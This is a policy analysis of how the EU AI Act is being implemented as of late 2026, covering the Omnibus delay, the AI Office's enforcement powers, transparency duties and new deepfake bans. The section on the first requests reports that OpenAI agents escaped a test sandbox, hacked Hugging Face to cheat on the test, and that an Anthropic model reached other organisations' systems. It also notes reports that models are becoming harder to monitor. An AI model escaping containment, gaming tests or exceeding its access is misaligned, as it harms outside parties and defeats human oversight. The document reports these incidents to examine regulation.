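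The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which could have examined a shorter or partial delay. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that no options could meaningfully be compared. An accompanying staff document estimated the savings from the whole proposal, which the Commission put at €297 million to €433 million. That was a poor substitute for an impact assessment, because the Commission could have postponed only some of the duties, and the choice affected the people the Act is meant to protect.

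Raposo, a critic of the Omnibus, argued in September 2026 that it had only provided more time. Four months into the 16-month extension, this looks about right. The one standard cited since then was nearly finished before the Omnibus entered into force, and the classification guidelines are still outstanding. But providing more time was also the stated purpose, and almost a year remains before the Annex III rules apply. The extension will have been useful if the remaining standards arrive early enough in 2027 for companies to use them.

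Other critics object that the delay leaves people unprotected. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool in 2027 can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law. However, the European Commission's overview of the Act describes existing legislation as "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI, and uses hiring decisions as an example of how hard unfair treatment can be to detect. By the Commission's reasoning, the delay leaves applicants less protected, even if nobody has measured the effect.

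The same critics say that the Omnibus rewards lateness, and they have a good point. Companies that prepared for August 2026 bore costs that their slower competitors could put off. The standards bodies, the member states and the Commission all missed deadlines, and as a result companies got more time to comply and the public got less protection. Fixed dates are better in this respect than the Commission's proposal, under which further delays would have postponed the rules automatically. But the instruction for the Commission to have its support ready "in due time" appears only in a recital, which is not binding. If the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement.

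## From August 2026: enforcement, transparency duties and the work still due

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the rest. On that day the transparency rules of Article 50 took effect, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of GPAI providers, which had applied for a year. Since then, the AI Office has sent its first formal requests for information, and the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

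### The powers over model providers

The Office can request information, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, and, at the most severe, take the model off the market and fine its provider. It can evaluate a model if the answers to a request don't show whether the provider complies. Before August it had to rely on providers' goodwill. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

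The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so even a small developer could in principle face a fine of that size. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that a provider can also be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. For the largest providers, losing access to the EU market would probably cost more than any fine.

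The Commission also needed an implementing act to set out the procedure for evaluations and fines. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April. The final act, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, is dated 20 July and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers began. The delay did no visible harm, because the Office sent its first formal requests two weeks later.

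The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a copy of the regulation, sets out what the Commission can do in an evaluation. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, with at least as much access as the provider's own staff have. It can make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts after checking, among other things, whether they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors in the previous 12 months.

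To impose a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if it has provisionally found an infringement and there is a risk of serious harm. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine.

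### The powers over AI systems

The AI Act treats a model and a product built on it separately, and national authorities supervise most products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, makes the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of these products.

One group consists of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying GPAI model. The Office supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, but not a customer service chatbot that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. Exceptions apply to regulated products such as medical devices, to critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

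The other group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission already supervises these services under that law, and the legislators wanted it to apply both laws consistently.

Articles 75a to 75d set out the Office's powers over these systems. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms, with a court's permission where national law requires it. The articles on models give it no such right of entry. The Office can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding, or charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with an order. The Act's highest fines apply to banned systems.

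National authorities can ask the Office to look into a system it supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. If the Office declines, the authorities cannot take over the case.

### Who does the work

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's model evaluation unit at 36 people just before its enforcement powers began. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave a broader count of 40 staff working on AI safety, out of 140 in the Office. By either count, a few dozen officials have to check the claims of companies that employ far more specialists and usually pay them better.

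The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The Commission was expanding its staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes plans to also draw on outside help from the 60-member scientific panel and specialised AI safety firms. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, but that capacity is meant to be operational only by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

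The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels could save investigators some work, since an employee may know about a problem that an outside test would miss.

With so few staff, the Office has to choose its cases, and people disagree about which ones matter most. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not neglect fundamental rights by devoting its resources only to hacking and loss of control. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, hoped the Office would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Most of the cases that have become public so far concern security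 and loss of control.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He found the Office very cooperative before August. He takes the requests to show that it now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

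The Commission didn't name the providers it questioned. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases began with incidents that both companies disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment in July. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three organisations.

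The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

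In November, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission had not confirmed this by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

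The Commission has moved from a first request to a possible investigation in about four months, using only its mildest powers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask it to go further, with evaluations, fines and market removal where needed. They also point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. This is a good argument for evaluating models soon, since a written reply about containment is hard to verify without testing. A tougher approach is also politically risky, because the Trump administration has treated enforcement of EU digital rules as an attack on American business. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

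### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may not have the power to punish the two companies for their incidents, which happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models from the Act until the models are on the market or in service. Legislators wanted to avoid undermining research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* page. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act applied to the incidents.

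One argument for applying the Act is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's test had real-world effects because its agents attacked a real company. However, OpenAI had planned a contained test, and calling an accident a real-world test stretches the term. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes.

The outcome could also depend on when each model was released. MLex described OpenAI's models as unreleased, which would favour the company. Stan wrote that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exemption would not apply, because its wording covers only testing before release.

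Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally, even if no customer has access to it. That argument would apply if the developers' own staff were already using the models for ordinary work, but not to a model that existed only in a test environment.

The Commission's best argument is probably about risk assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU, so an escape is evidence of how well they manage risk, even if the test itself was exempt. The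 companies could reply that Article 55 applies to each model separately, and that the escaped models were not yet covered.

If the companies' reading is right, the Commission could not fine them under the Act for harm that an unreleased model causes during a test. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating to cover such harm, according to MLex. An update would require another amending law, so the Commission is more likely to decide first whether the Act already applies, followed by the EU's Court of Justice if a company challenges that decision.

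### Transparency from August, with extra time for marking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

The voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling was ready before these duties applied. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the start of August. This was many more than signed the GPAI code, although far more companies generate content than develop large models.

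It is less clear whether the Commission finalised its guidelines on Article 50 in time. Its press release on the start of enforcement linked to "draft guidelines". *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), linked to a separate press release on the guidelines, which may mean that the Commission had just adopted them. At best, companies received the final text at about the time the duties took effect.

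The Omnibus gave providers more time to add the machine-readable marks. An image generator launched in May 2026 did not need them until 2 December, while one launched in September needed them from its first day. The extra four months did not apply to the other duties, so a company that used the older generator to publish a deepfake in August had to label it immediately.

### The bans of December 2026

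Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Legislators were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images.

A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce such material. A general image generator can also fall under the bans if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce such material without major technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A person or organisation using a system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose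 of making such material.

The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish images or edits that do not expose more of a person's body, such as changing the background. Police work and safety testing can be exempt from the ban on child sexual abuse material where national law allows them.

The hardest cases will be about whether safeguards are adequate. The Omnibus refers to the state of the art, which changes quickly, and to whether safeguards demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such material. It also takes into account how a system is released. Developers of open-source generators have less control than a company with a web service, because users can run the software on their own computers and remove its filters.

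Unlike the first eight bans, these came with enforcement powers from the first day. The AI Office is responsible for generators that run on their provider's own model or form part of a very large platform. National authorities handle most others, including many small nudification apps, so enforcement will depend heavily on whether member states have appointed and funded those authorities.

### What is still due

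From 2 December 2027, certain companies and public bodies that deploy Annex III systems must assess how a system could affect people's rights before they start using it, and report the results to their national authority. The AI Office published a draft template for this fundamental rights impact assessment in November 2026. Deployers will have to use the final version.

Scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council makes the timetable for the delegated acts tight. Some of these acts will limit duties under the AI Act that duplicate product safety law. The Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2027, but the objection period of three to six months starts only after adoption. Manufacturers might not know which duties they can skip until February 2028, six months before the rules apply to their products. The machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Commission should adopt them by the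 start of April 2028 to allow for up to four months of scrutiny.

Several tasks have no date. The Commission must request standards that cover both the AI Act and product law, write guidelines on simpler quality management for small firms, and publish examples of how to support AI literacy. Its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems are overdue.

| Date | What is due | Who owes it | Status on 6 December 2026 |
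|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline; comments close 15 January 2027 | Template for the fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Office | Draft published |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product safety law | Commission | Not yet due |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting duties that duplicate product safety law | Commission | Not yet due |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in operation per member state, alone or shared | Member states | Not yet due; originally due 2 August 2026 |
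| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans | Commission | Not yet due; originally due 2 February 2026 as a binding template |
| 2 August 2028 (date by which the rules must apply) | Delegated acts adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Commission | Not yet due |
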